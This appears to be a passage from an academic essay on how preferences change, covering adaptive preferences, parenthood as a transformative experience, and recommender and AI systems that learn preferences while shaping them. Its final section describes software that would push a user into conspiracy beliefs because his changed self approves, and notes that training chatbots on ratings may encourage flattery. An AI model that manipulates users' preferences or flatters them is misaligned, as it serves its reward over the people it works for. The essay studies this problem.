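In the model, the order in which people learn things can also matter. Two voters with the same preferences may both discover that a politician is corrupt and belongs to their favourite party. The one who learns about the party first may decide to ignore the corruption, while the other holds it against him. Both end up with the same information, so the criterion of informed choice does not determine which of them has the true preference.

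However, the employer decides what should count, whereas nothing suggests that the French voters decided to care more about immigration. Immigration came to matter more to them after they read about it, probably without their noticing why.

### The fox and the grapes

This contrast is central to Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes*, which made adaptive preferences a standard problem in philosophy. A preference is adaptive if a person has it because she has adjusted to a narrow range of options. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. He neither chooses nor notices the process that fits his desires to what he can get. A Buddhist may also want less than he used to, but he has worked at it deliberately.

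Elster used the fox to argue against utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's desires. By that standard, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he could not have them. If people's desires adapted completely to what they could have, any policy would satisfy them, so their desires could not help anyone choose between policies.

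Taken literally, the fable is about a false belief. The fox still likes sweet grapes, and one taste would correct him. A fox who has stopped caring for grapes of any kind is a harder case. He has made no mistake about them, so someone who wants to discount his indifference has to object to how it developed.

The French voters show how hard it is to state that objection. A criterion that discounts preferences produced by deception would discount the support Le Pen gained from people who had read her claims, but not the support she gained from people who had read only official statistics, even if both gains came from the same shift of attention. A criterion that discounts any preference formed through a process the person did not notice would discount both gains, along with much of what people come to care about by following the news.

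### Contentment and bargains

According to *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, a paper on young people who had rejected higher education, Elster's interest in adaptation was in how people rationalise after the fact, while the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum were more concerned with self-denial. Sen often cited a health survey from 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of the widowers surveyed said their health was poor or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows were generally more deprived.

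Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes severely malnourished women in a dry district of Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they apparently felt no anger about it and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker.

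Such cases are good evidence that people's reports of contentment can be a poor guide to their well-being. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that many writers reject happiness as a measure of well-being for this reason. But the cases are weaker evidence of what the women wanted. The Bengali widows may have misjudged their health, or thought it improper to complain to a stranger. The women in Andhra Pradesh had a false belief about their own nutrition. If they had always wanted to be healthy, learning that they were malnourished corrected that belief, and their new demands served an aim they already had.

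In other cases the person understands her situation. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader argued that many preferences that look like submission are sensible bargains. For example, a woman may serve her husband and sons first and eat what is left. If she depends on them for her home and for support in old age, their goodwill may be worth more to her than a bigger meal. Her preference for the smaller portion is derived, and the belief behind it may be true. An income of her own might be enough for her to start eating properly, without anyone correcting her facts or teaching her self-respect.

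Khader thinks some such preferences are harmful. She counts a preference as adaptive in the worrying sense if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, if she acquired it under bad conditions, and if she would probably give it up after thinking it over and living under better ones. Besides establishing how the preference arose, someone applying this definition has to say what basic flourishing requires, and the woman might disagree. The definition is useful to an aid worker deciding whom to help, but it partly replaces the question of what the woman wants with the question of what is good for her.

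*In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) avoids this by using the person's own appraisal to separate irrational adaptive preferences from the many it considers fully rational. This respects her view of her own life, but it is very close to the criterion of endorsement. If her appraisal decides the matter, how she acquired the preference matters only if she thinks it does. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, observes that few writers would dismiss adaptive preferences entirely. A man who loses a leg and comes to prefer swimming to running has adjusted to a narrower range of options, but nobody would tell him that he really wants to run.

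### Restoring a goal or installing one

People who try to undo an adaptive preference often say they are giving someone back what she really wanted. This is true of the fox, who jumped for the grapes before he despised them. Elster suggests that an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the old options return, whereas a preference that comes from experience does not. If the fox wants the grapes again as soon as someone lowers the branch, his old goal has returned without persuasion.

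Most of the pupils in Haryana do not fit this description. The boys had not adjusted to a lack of options, since the customs the classes criticised gave them more freedom and less housework than their sisters. Yet two years after the programme, its effect on attitudes was twice as large among boys as among girls. The classes either taught the boys a new aim or led them to apply a principle of fairness more widely, rather than releasing a desire that hardship had suppressed.

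Girls are better candidates for adaptation, but they had not lowered their hopes to match their prospects. At the start, 72% expected to have a white-collar job at 25, though few young women in the region were employed, and the programme did not raise their aspirations further. Adaptation might come later. Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran (2015), in *Intergenerational Transmission of Gender Attitudes*, found that mothers of pupils in the same schools were much less supportive of equality than the girls were. Women's views may change as they age, or the generations may differ. Between the two later surveys, pupils who never had the classes became more supportive of equality, so there was no general sign of adaptation at 17.

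To distinguish restoring a goal from installing one, a researcher could widen people's options without arguing for any of them. A woman who takes a job as soon as one is available and her relatives do not object probably wanted it already. If she accepts the same job only after 20 hours of discussion, the discussion may have created the wish, or it may have given her the confidence to act on an old one. The researcher would therefore need a record of what she wanted beforehand.

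For some people no such record could exist. A woman who grew up expecting to stay at home may never have had a different preference to restore. There may still be excellent reasons, based on justice or her welfare, to offer her a job or to argue with her about what women can do. These reasons do not depend on the claim that she secretly wanted a career.

### The problem of upbringing

If a preference is suspect because it came from an influence the person did not choose, nearly everything people learn as children is suspect. Before the classes began, Dhar and colleagues surveyed 5,483 parent-child pairs in the Haryana schools. When a parent held a discriminatory view, the child was about 15 percentage points more likely to hold it too, and mothers had about one and a half times as much influence as fathers. Some of this link may reflect surroundings that parents and children share. But the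 12-year-olds had presumably not reached their views by weighing the arguments, whether their parents held discriminatory views or believed in equality.

In some ways, the classes were a better influence than home. The teachers made their aim plain, asked pupils what they thought and encouraged them to discuss the lessons with their families. But the classes were also more coercive, because the government put them on the timetable and gave parents no way to opt out. The distinction between a special intervention and an ordinary upbringing may not last. Scaling Community of Practice's *The Classroom Revolution* reports that the neighbouring state of Punjab has launched a school curriculum modelled on the programme. A child taught there that girls and boys should share the housework will get that view much as other children get the opposite one, from an adult whose job is to bring them up.

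In 1991 the philosopher John Christman proposed a version of the criterion that does not rule out every preference formed by upbringing. On his view, a preference is a person's own if she would not have resisted the process that produced it had she paid attention to that process, provided that nothing had impaired her ability to reflect. This accounts well for the men in Riyadh, who would probably have objected to being ruled by opinions that most of their neighbours did not hold. In France, voters who read the correction learned that Le Pen's figures were false, but nobody told them that merely reading about immigration could change their vote. If they had known this and still preferred her, there would be a stronger case, by this test, for calling the preference their own.

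The test is less helpful in Haryana, because the process has shaped the person who judges it. A young man who came to believe in equality through the classes will probably be glad he took them. His cousin, whose school has no such classes and who learned from his mother that a wife belongs at home, may be equally grateful to her. Christman's proviso would disqualify a belief acquired under hypnosis or terror, but neither the mother nor the teacher need have damaged the boys' ability to reflect. Each cousin can therefore claim his view as his own, and anyone who thinks only one of them is right about women has to argue for that on other grounds.

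## Experiences that change what a person values: parenthood

The pupils in Haryana did not choose the influences that formed their views, but adults sometimes choose an experience that they expect to change what they value. The standard example in philosophy is having a first child. Many people count such a change as an improvement if the person is glad of it afterwards. This test relies on endorsement by the person whose values have already changed.

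In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) argues that people cannot rationally decide whether to have a child by comparing expected utilities, because they have no way of estimating what having a child would be worth to them. Most people approach the decision this way. A couple imagine what it would be like to have a child and what it would be like to remain childless, and choose the life they expect to prefer.

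Paul borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a brilliant scientist, has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows all the science of colour, but she does not know what it is like to see red until she leaves. Paul adds that Mary therefore can't tell whether red will delight or terrify her, or how strongly. Any value she puts on the experience in advance is a guess that could be right only by luck.

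On Paul's view, a person without children is in Mary's position. Nothing such a woman has experienced resembles carrying, seeing and touching her own newborn, so she can't use her past to predict what having a child would be like. A man who stays childless because he is sure he would hate being a father is guessing too. Paul denies that people can choose rationally by imagining what parenthood would be like, but she does not think it wrong or foolish to have children or to remain childless.

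### Learning and changing at once

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches something that a person can learn only by having it. She calls it personally transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Epistemic transformation is a kind of learning, whereas a change in core preferences is a goal change. Either can happen without the other. Someone who tries Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread, learns what it tastes like and otherwise stays the same. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Fernando, who would like to commit a tenth of his pension to charity but expects that by retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children. Fernando's values will change, though there is nothing he can learn only by experience.

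The birth, exhaustion and hormonal changes that come with a first child tend to teach parents what parenthood is like and also change what they care about. Paul adds that the change in preferences may depend on what having the child feels like. If so, a woman who can't predict that feeling can't predict whether she will care less about her career or love her cat as much. When a new mother turns down a promotion she once wanted, she may have discovered that caring for a baby is more rewarding than she had imagined, or she may now care less about work.

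Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know about parenthood before having a child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports several of their arguments. Elizabeth Harman suggests that someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has some evidence of what it is like. Nathaniel Sharadin points out that graduate students already know how it feels to be short of sleep and money. A blog post, *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025), adds that people deciding whether to have a second or third child have direct experience of being a parent.

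Paul replies that looking after a niece does not produce the same bond or hormones. If helping to raise a sibling did teach Harman what parenthood is like, then on Paul's view Harman had already been transformed. The point about later children is correct but does not help with the decision to have a first child. It also raises a problem for the criterion of informed choice. Parents know what parenthood is like, much as pharmacists know what is in an aspirin, but they may have acquired new basic preferences while finding out.

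In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argue that a person can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. They imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe what they saw. Looking is plainly reasonable. Parenthood is less reliably enjoyable. Many of the studies that Paul cites found that parents with children at home were less satisfied with their lives on average, while others found fathers, but not mothers, more satisfied. Paul also finds it bizarre that Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy, should stay childless because of the average satisfaction of parents.

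Averages can mislead in another way. In an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss, half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do, so a woman who may decline one does not know that her own chance is 50%. These are good reasons for caution, but people make many reasonable decisions on rough forecasts. Sally can treat her lifelong wish as some evidence about herself, so her ignorance seems to be a matter of degree. Even with a perfect forecast, she would still have to decide whether to choose by the values she has now or by those she would have as a mother.

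### Whether tastes really change

George Stigler and Gary Becker, who held in 1977 that tastes stay fixed, would deny that the new mother's goals had changed. One of their main examples was music. People who listen to a lot of good music tend to want more of it, and Stigler and Becker explained this without assuming that their tastes change. In their account, people value the appreciation of music, which they produce by combining time with skill. Listening builds skill, so each hour yields more appreciation, and people seek more of it with the tastes they always had.

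Suppose a woman with skill *S* gets *S* × *h* units of appreciation from *h* hours of music a week. She values *m* units at 4√*m*, and each hour costs her 2, because she could have spent it on something else. She picks the *h* that makes

4√(*S* × *h*) − 2*h*

as large as possible, which turns out to be *h* = *S*. As a beginner with a skill of 1, she listens for one hour a week. Once practice has raised her skill to 3, she listens for three. Her friends would say that she has come to like music more, but the formula for what she values is the same. A listener who wanted only a fixed amount of appreciation would use her new skill to get it in less time.

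Parents who give up seeing their friends may also have kept their old tastes. An evening out now means paying a babysitter and being tired the next day, and months of practice have made them better at enjoying a baby. The expense and tiredness must explain part of the change, and one could find out how much by giving them a free babysitter and a good night's sleep. But if they still stay at home, Stigler and Becker can attribute that to skill, and nobody can take the skill away to check. Pettigrew has watched friends become parents and thinks that for some of them the values themselves changed. They like their friends as much as before, but they now value time with their child more than time with friends.

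In 2009 the philosopher Richard Bradley examined the fixed-tastes thesis using Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory. In that theory, the value of a prospect is the average value of the more specific ways it could come about, weighted by their probabilities. Say a woman gives parenthood a 40% chance of being absorbing, which would be worth 8 to her, and a 60% chance of being draining, which would be worth −2. Parenthood is then worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × (−2) = 2 to her. If she comes to value it at 6, she may only have learned that the chance of its being absorbing is 80%, since 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−2) = 6. If she comes to value it at 9, at least one of the two values must have changed, because no average of 8 and −2 is as high as 9. The fixed-tastes thesis is the special case in which only the probabilities ever change.

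A defender of the thesis could divide "absorbing" into more specific possibilities, some of which were worth more than 8 to her all along. Jeffrey's theory sets no limit on such divisions, so the defender can always find a description on which her tastes stayed the same. But this assumes that she already had a settled value for a feeling she could not imagine, which is hard to believe if Paul is even roughly right about Mary.

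A parent's bond with a particular child is another reason to think that basic preferences change. Pettigrew imagines Deborah, who has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about 40, but if she waits three months, there will be no danger. She much prefers to wait. Yet if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she would not swap it for the healthy one she could have had. If she waits, she will presumably feel the same about the healthy child. These two possible later preferences can't both be discoveries about which child it was better to have, because they contradict each other.

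One could answer that Deborah has always had a general preference for her own child, whichever child that turns out to be. This may well be true of her, but the answer is less convincing for someone who never wanted a child, had one by accident, and now would not want to be without the child.

### Choosing for a later self

Suppose the woman who values parenthood at 2 expects to value it at 9 if she becomes a mother. At 20 she was keen to have children. The table shows how she rates each life at three times. The last column gives the rating she would have after choosing that life.

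| | At 20 | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a child | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Stays childless | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Staying childless scores 6 on her present values, and having a child scores 2. If she instead compares how satisfied she would be in each future, having a child scores higher, 9 to 6.

In Paul's own proposal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the woman sets such figures aside and asks whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she would become. If so, she can rationally have a child for the sake of the discovery, and if not, she can rationally decline. Critics object that curiosity is a poor reason to create a person who will need looking after. The philosopher Agnes Callard adds that curiosity can't help someone choose between two experiences that would both transform her. The wish for discovery is also one of the woman's present preferences,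 so under Paul's proposal she would still decide by her present preferences while ignoring most of them.

Pettigrew compares a person to a university or a company, made up of her past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. In his view, the present self should give each self a weight, take the weighted average of their ratings of each life, and choose the life with the higher average. He would use her present beliefs to judge how likely each future is.

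If the woman ignores her past and gives her present and later selves half the weight each, having a child scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5. Staying childless scores 6, so she stays childless. If she instead gives her present self a weight of 0.3 and her later self 0.7, having a child scores 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 9 = 6.9, which is higher than 6. The answer changes when the later self's weight passes four-sevenths, or about 57%. Counting her past self can also change the answer. With a weight of 0.2 for her 20-year-old self and 0.4 for each of the others, having a child scores 1.6 + 0.8 + 3.6 = 6, and staying childless scores 0.6 + 2.4 + 2.4 = 5.4.

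The result therefore depends on the weights. Pettigrew would base them on how closely the selves are connected through shared memories and beliefs, shared values, and sacrifices one self has made for another. This seems sensible, but it means the more parenthood would change the woman, the less the happiness of the mother she would become counts. If she expects to become so different that she gives the mother a weight of 0.3, having a child scores 4.1. Someone who thinks people should welcome such changes would set the weights differently, and averaging gives no way to tell which weights are right.

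The averaging also assumes that a mother's 9 and a childless woman's 6 are on the same scale. If mothers merely feel everything more intensely, a mother's 9 might equal only a 5 on the childless woman's scale. Then no weighting of the woman's present and later selves would favour having a child. Pettigrew discusses ways of matching the scales, but Paul doubts that such comparisons are meaningful, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She also objects that his method treats a person's future self as somebody else.

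The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought that decision theory did not apply here. In *Big Decisions* (2006) she compared it to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or galaxies. As Oxford University Press (2021) explains her view, a shopper facing identical boxes of corn flakes has nothing to deliberate about and simply picks one. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit used the word "opting" for the other extreme, a choice that changes both a person's beliefs and her values, so that she emerges as a different person. Decision theory requires a fixed set of values, but someone who is opting has one set before the choice and another after it.

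She could say that choosing Pettigrew's weights is another unguided choice. That goes a little too far, because he gives reasons for the weights, but reasonable people could easily end up on different sides of 57%. Ullmann-Margalit advised acting reasonably by taking small, reversible steps, as couples do when they live together before marrying. Prospective parents have fewer such steps, since they can look after a nephew for a month but can't undo having a child of their own.

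*Decisions about Decisions* (2023), by Cass Sunstein, recommends that people who are opting (making a choice likely to change what they value) ask which choice would make their lives better rather than which satisfies their preferences. This is probably good advice for a woman with two conflicting sets of preferences. But it doesn't settle which set is truly hers, and she still needs an account of what makes a life better.

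### Working towards a value

Callard argues that people's values change gradually, not in a sudden leap. In her account of aspiration, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, people often work towards a value they only partly grasp. A novice who wants to appreciate wine can't yet taste what is good about it, but has a provisional reason to keep tasting and paying attention, which Callard calls a proleptic reason. She thinks many parents have aspired in this way, spending years thinking and learning about parenthood, so the decision to have a child is one step in a longer change.

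On this view, the change is a kind of learning about value. In *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Callard says that to value something is to be disposed to believe it is valuable, to want to engage with it, and to have feelings about it, such as grief at its loss. A person can test the belief for truth, but not the wanting or the feeling. Her co-host, the economist Robin Hanson, says people should re-examine their values because they picked up most of them hastily. Callard replies that people improve their values by learning to value more fully something they already value, while other things come to matter less. A woman who mildly enjoys her friends' children could do this by spending more time with them.

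Callard explains well how someone can have a reason to change before she knows exactly what she is changing into. But people can work towards bad values just as patiently. Williams's Owen Wingrave could have tried to acquire his family's reverence for military honour, and he would have described his growing enthusiasm as learning. We can call an aspiring mother's change learning and Owen's indoctrination only if we have some independent reason to think that caring for a child is worth more than dying for family honour. Callard's account also leaves out parents who did not plan to have a child, although their values may change just as much.

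Mathematicians have studied a more modest kind of learning about value. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good showed that free information never lowers the expected utility of a person who will use it to choose. London and Mohseni (2025) prove a similar result for reflection on one's own values in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. Suppose a couple value having a child at 5 and staying childless at 4, but haven't considered whether one of them should stop working if they have a child. They expect one arrangement to be worth 8 and the other 2, but don't yet know which. If they had a child without thinking about this, they would be equally likely to end up with either arrangement, for an average of 5. If they think first, they can choose the one worth 8.

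The proof requires that the value a person now gives an option equal the average value they expect to give it after reflection. They must also be unsure what they will conclude, and the decision to reflect must not be evidence about the options. Reflection must also take no time or effort. If it does, and it brings smaller and smaller gains, they should stop when the next gain is no longer worth the time and effort.

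London and Mohseni distinguish their result from the problem of transformative experience because their result concerns people working out in more detail what they already care about. The couple can compare the two arrangements before choosing, whereas a woman who learns the value of parenthood by becoming a parent learns it only after she has chosen.

The woman in the table also violates the first condition, since she values parenthood at 2 and expects to value it at 9. If she thought motherhood would simply teach her its true worth, she should already value it at 9, just as someone sure that tomorrow's reliable forecast will predict rain should expect rain today. By keeping her rating at 2, she treats the coming change as a change of goal. Anyone facing such a decision can ask whether expecting a new opinion makes her more inclined to hold it now. Her answer would show how she regards the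 change, though she could be mistaken about it.

### Being glad afterwards

Relatives often tell a hesitant woman that she will be glad once the baby arrives, and they may well be right. In a footnote to *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit mentions a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. If later approval is the test, he chose correctly. But his earlier self had not wanted to become someone who would be happy like that, and Ullmann-Margalit asks on whose behalf anyone could say whether he chose correctly.

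The criterion fails if a thorough enough change makes the person approve of it. Schwenkler (2020), in *Risking Belief*, describes a secret agent who must infiltrate an extremist group and fears that its members will win her over. If they do, she will consider her new beliefs an improvement, whether or not she reached them by good reasoning. The same problem affects Thaler and Sunstein's standard that a nudge should make people better off as judged by themselves. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses the worry that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it has changed their values.

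Pettigrew also argues that gladness rests on the wrong comparison. He imagines a choice between two set menus. The first serves lemon sorbet and comes with a pill that makes the diner love sorbet, but love chocolate ice cream even more. The second serves chocolate ice cream and comes with a pill that makes him hate both desserts, but hate the ice cream slightly less. He will be glad that he didn't get the other dessert only if he chooses the second menu, yet the first is obviously better.

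Suppose, similarly, that as a mother our woman would value motherhood at 5 instead of 9, and childlessness at only 1. She would be very glad she had the baby. But if she had stayed childless, she would have valued her life at 6, both now and later. She would be so glad largely because she had come to value childlessness less, and that is a life she would never live. Bykvist's *Prudence for changing selves* (2006) likewise holds that how a person would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant to what she should do.

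Regret is just as unreliable. Bykvist considers someone who will wish she were single if she marries, and wish she were married if she doesn't. If later approval were the test, both choices would fail. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh wants to write a novel that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards, so she would be disappointed with the result. Her disappointment may come from having learned to judge novels better, and it would not show that she shouldn't have written the book.

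Defenders of later approval can reply that real experiences do not guarantee it. Some parents suffer from postnatal depression, and some regret having children, so a parent's gladness is some evidence that their values have improved. The strength of that evidence depends on how often people would be glad even if their values had not improved. If 90% of people whose values had improved were glad, and so were 80% of those whom the experience had merely moulded, a person's gladness would multiply the odds of improvement by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. If a pill made everyone love whatever life they had, the factor would be 1, and gladness would be no evidence of improvement.

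Another reply is to examine how the approval came about. In a passage that Schwenkler quotes, Paul asks where the line falls between learning from an experience and having one's preferences controlled by it. One sign of learning is that the person could have reached the opposite conclusion. A mother's approval is more credible if she notices what she has lost, can say what was hard, and would have admitted it if motherhood had disappointed her than if she can no longer imagine why anyone would want to be childless. But hormones and habit may influence even a very candid mother without her noticing.

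Approval both before and after the change is better evidence still. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more. He knows that spending time with his friend Gail will have that effect. If he does so and is pleased with the result, his earlier and later selves agree about the change. The man who dreaded becoming boring approved only afterwards. His earlier self would have approved too if he had hoped that a child would make him care less about being interesting.

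## Software that learns preferences while influencing them

Giang knows that time with Gail will change him, and he wants the change. People who open a social media feed or talk to an AI assistant have seldom agreed to such a specific change. The software infers what they want from what they click, watch or ask for, then chooses what to show them next, which affects their later choices. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, warn that this can become a runaway loop, because people often come to like things after they have started doing them. Any selection of posts has some effect, so designers can't avoid influencing people. They need a practical rule for which influence is legitimate, and software must be able to apply it to millions of people using mainly data about their behaviour.

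### One click, several explanations

The rescaling proof showed that even a perfectly consistent person's bets don't let an observer separate her beliefs from her values. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a broader result that also covers people who may be irrational. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents her goals by assigning a number to each action in each situation, and a planner, which contains all her biases and turns those goals into behaviour, the only part an observer sees.

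Suppose a feed offers a woman political quarrels and recipes, and she always opens the quarrels. Each row of the table gives one explanation for her choice.

| Worth of the quarrel | Worth of the recipe | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes whichever is worth more |
| −1 | 0 | Takes whichever is worth less |
| 0 | 0 | Opens the quarrel whatever it is worth |
| 1 | 3 | Adds 4 to anything that makes her angry, then takes the higher total |

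The first woman is rational and likes quarrels, while the second is anti-rational and has the opposite goals. The fourth resembles the phone users who gave in to temptation. One could add a row for any other pair of values, because for any goals, some way of choosing leads to the same click. Watching her for longer would not help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

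When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. To get from the first row to the second, a programmer puts one minus sign in front of the woman's goals and another in front of her way of choosing. The two signs cancel and add almost nothing to the program's length, so we cannot use simplicity to tell her goals from their exact opposite.

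It also fails to rule out empty explanations. A program can describe everything the woman does and add that she values doing exactly that. Running any other explanation would also reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than this one. A realistic account has to include more, such as how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, an irrelevant number changed what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that the realistic account is longer than the empty ones. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the right answer is very short, but they would need to know the right answer first.

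People nonetheless judge each other's goals and lapses every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Software needs such assumptions too. A common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning they make mistakes at random but choose better options more often. In the usual formula, the odds of choosing one option over another are *e* raised to the difference in their worth. If the woman opens the quarrel 88% of the time, the odds are about 7.3 to 1, and the software infers that the quarrel is worth about 2 more to her than the recipe. It would make the same inference if the recipe were worth more to her but anger regularly led her to open the quarrel anyway.

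Armstrong and Mindermann describe a later method that starts with a noisily rational model of the planner and then adapts it to fit systematic errors. The method assumes that people are not too far from noisily rational, which excludes the woman who always takes what she values less. It also learns from supervised examples, in which somebody supplies the right answer. These could help separate the woman who likes quarrels from the one who is tempted by them, but only if whoever prepares the examples can already tell the two apart.

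### Ranking by clicks and by answers

A simpler assumption is that people can say what they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how far users' stated preferences differ from their engagement on Twitter, now called X. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes. In February 2023 the researchers collected, for each of 806 American users, the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then read the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

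The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations. All the differences are statistically significant.

| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
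| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so their behaviour suggests they prefer it. When asked, users say they like its selection very slightly more overall but like its political tweets less. This looks like the gap between what the phone users planned to do with their evenings and what they did, but the answers are an imperfect measure of goals too, because someone who says no to an upsetting tweet about a war may still want to know about the war.

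Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on the answers. They scored each tweet 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and kept each user's ten best out of about twenty. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement ranking. However, nearly all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on her own side. Attacks on her opponents were about as common as before. If she reads such a feed for a year, she will rarely see an argument that might change her mind, and her answers at the end will partly reflect that.

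The researchers could choose only from a small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement ranking had picked. A larger pool might contain polite tweets from the other side that users would welcome. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. This seems sensible, but it relies on the designers' view that hostility is bad as well as on what users said they wanted. Platforms also rarely have users' answers about what they want, though they have an enormous number of clicks.

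The most recent tweets are also not a record of what users wanted before any software influenced them. People tend to follow accounts they have seen in their feed, so the engagement ranking gradually changes whom they follow. A designer looking for a user's original preferences may instead find the results of last year's ranking.

### Bob before and after

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this situation in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Designers usually train software to maximise a single, fixed reward function. In the model, a person has several possible states of mind, each with its own reward function, and the software's actions help determine which state comes next. A person in one state can also evaluate what happens in another, as when someone sober says how he would like to be treated when drunk.

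In the main example, Bob starts out as his ordinary self, and software decides each day whether to show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he is a conspiracy theorist the next day. Otherwise, he is his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob values a day without conspiracy theories at 10 and a day with them at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he values a day without them at −100 and a day with them at 100. The table shows the total value of never showing him the theories and of always showing them, depending on whose preferences are used.

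| | Two days, never | Two days, always | Three days, never | Three days, always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | 20 | −200 | 30 | −300 |
| Bob's final preferences | 20 | 200 | 30 | 300 |
| His current preferences each day | 20 | 0 | 30 | 100 |

Software that maximises the satisfaction of Bob's initial preferences leaves him alone. If it goes by his final preferences, it converts him at once, even if it plans only one day ahead, since the converted Bob will approve. If it goes by his current preferences, it leaves him alone when it plans two days ahead but converts him when it plans three, because the later days then make up for the first. In each case, this is the best of all the possible policies, including those that show him the theories on only some days.

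Each standard somewhat resembles an existing practice. Recommendation software that adds up clicks over time uses current preferences. Developers who train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers come closer to using final preferences, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may encourage flattery. Relatives also use final preferences when they tell a hesitant woman that she will be glad once the baby arrives.

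Serving Bob's initial preferences would have gone badly wrong if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, even though initial preferences may seem the safest to serve. The software would have kept showing him conspiracy theories and pulled him back if he had begun to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. Software that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, even though he will hate being one.

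Making the software plan over a shorter period protects Bob in the two-day case, but it does not work in general. A misleading headline gets a click today but loses the reader's trust in the site later. Software can account for that loss only if it plans far enough ahead, which is one reason YouTube explored longer planning.

The same numbers can describe a case in which influence seems welcome. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she values being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once energised, she values a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the feed should leave Bob alone, but any rule based only on the numbers has to treat the two cases alike. One could object that the model omits important facts, such as the falsity of the conspiracy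 theories. Carroll and colleagues agree that designers could add such facts, but doubt that anyone could specify all the relevant ones in advance.

They propose a cautious rule that software may influence someone only if every version of the person it could bring about likes the result at least as much as if the software had done nothing. Ordinary Bob and tired Diana would both object, so the software must leave both alone. The rule protects people well but would forbid most of what a trainer or a teacher does. It also requires a definition of "doing nothing", which is hard to give for a feed that has to put some post at the top.

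### What people would want if they knew more

Designers could aim at an ideal version of Bob rather than choose between the actual ones. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an ideal AI would act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Carroll and colleagues describe this as what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. Applied to a single person, this is an informed-preference criterion with some endorsement added, so the objections to a fully informed adviser apply to it. A feed's designers cannot observe this ideal person or check the feed's predictions about what that person would want.

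Franklin and colleagues point out that ideals of this kind usually assume calm, careful reflection, but some people feel their truest preferences emerge when they are emotional and absorbed in something. Whoever defines the ideal must either respect or overrule that view. In Yudkowsky's version, the software would need a model of the sort of person the user wishes she were, and it may have influenced that wish too.

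### A rule about factual error

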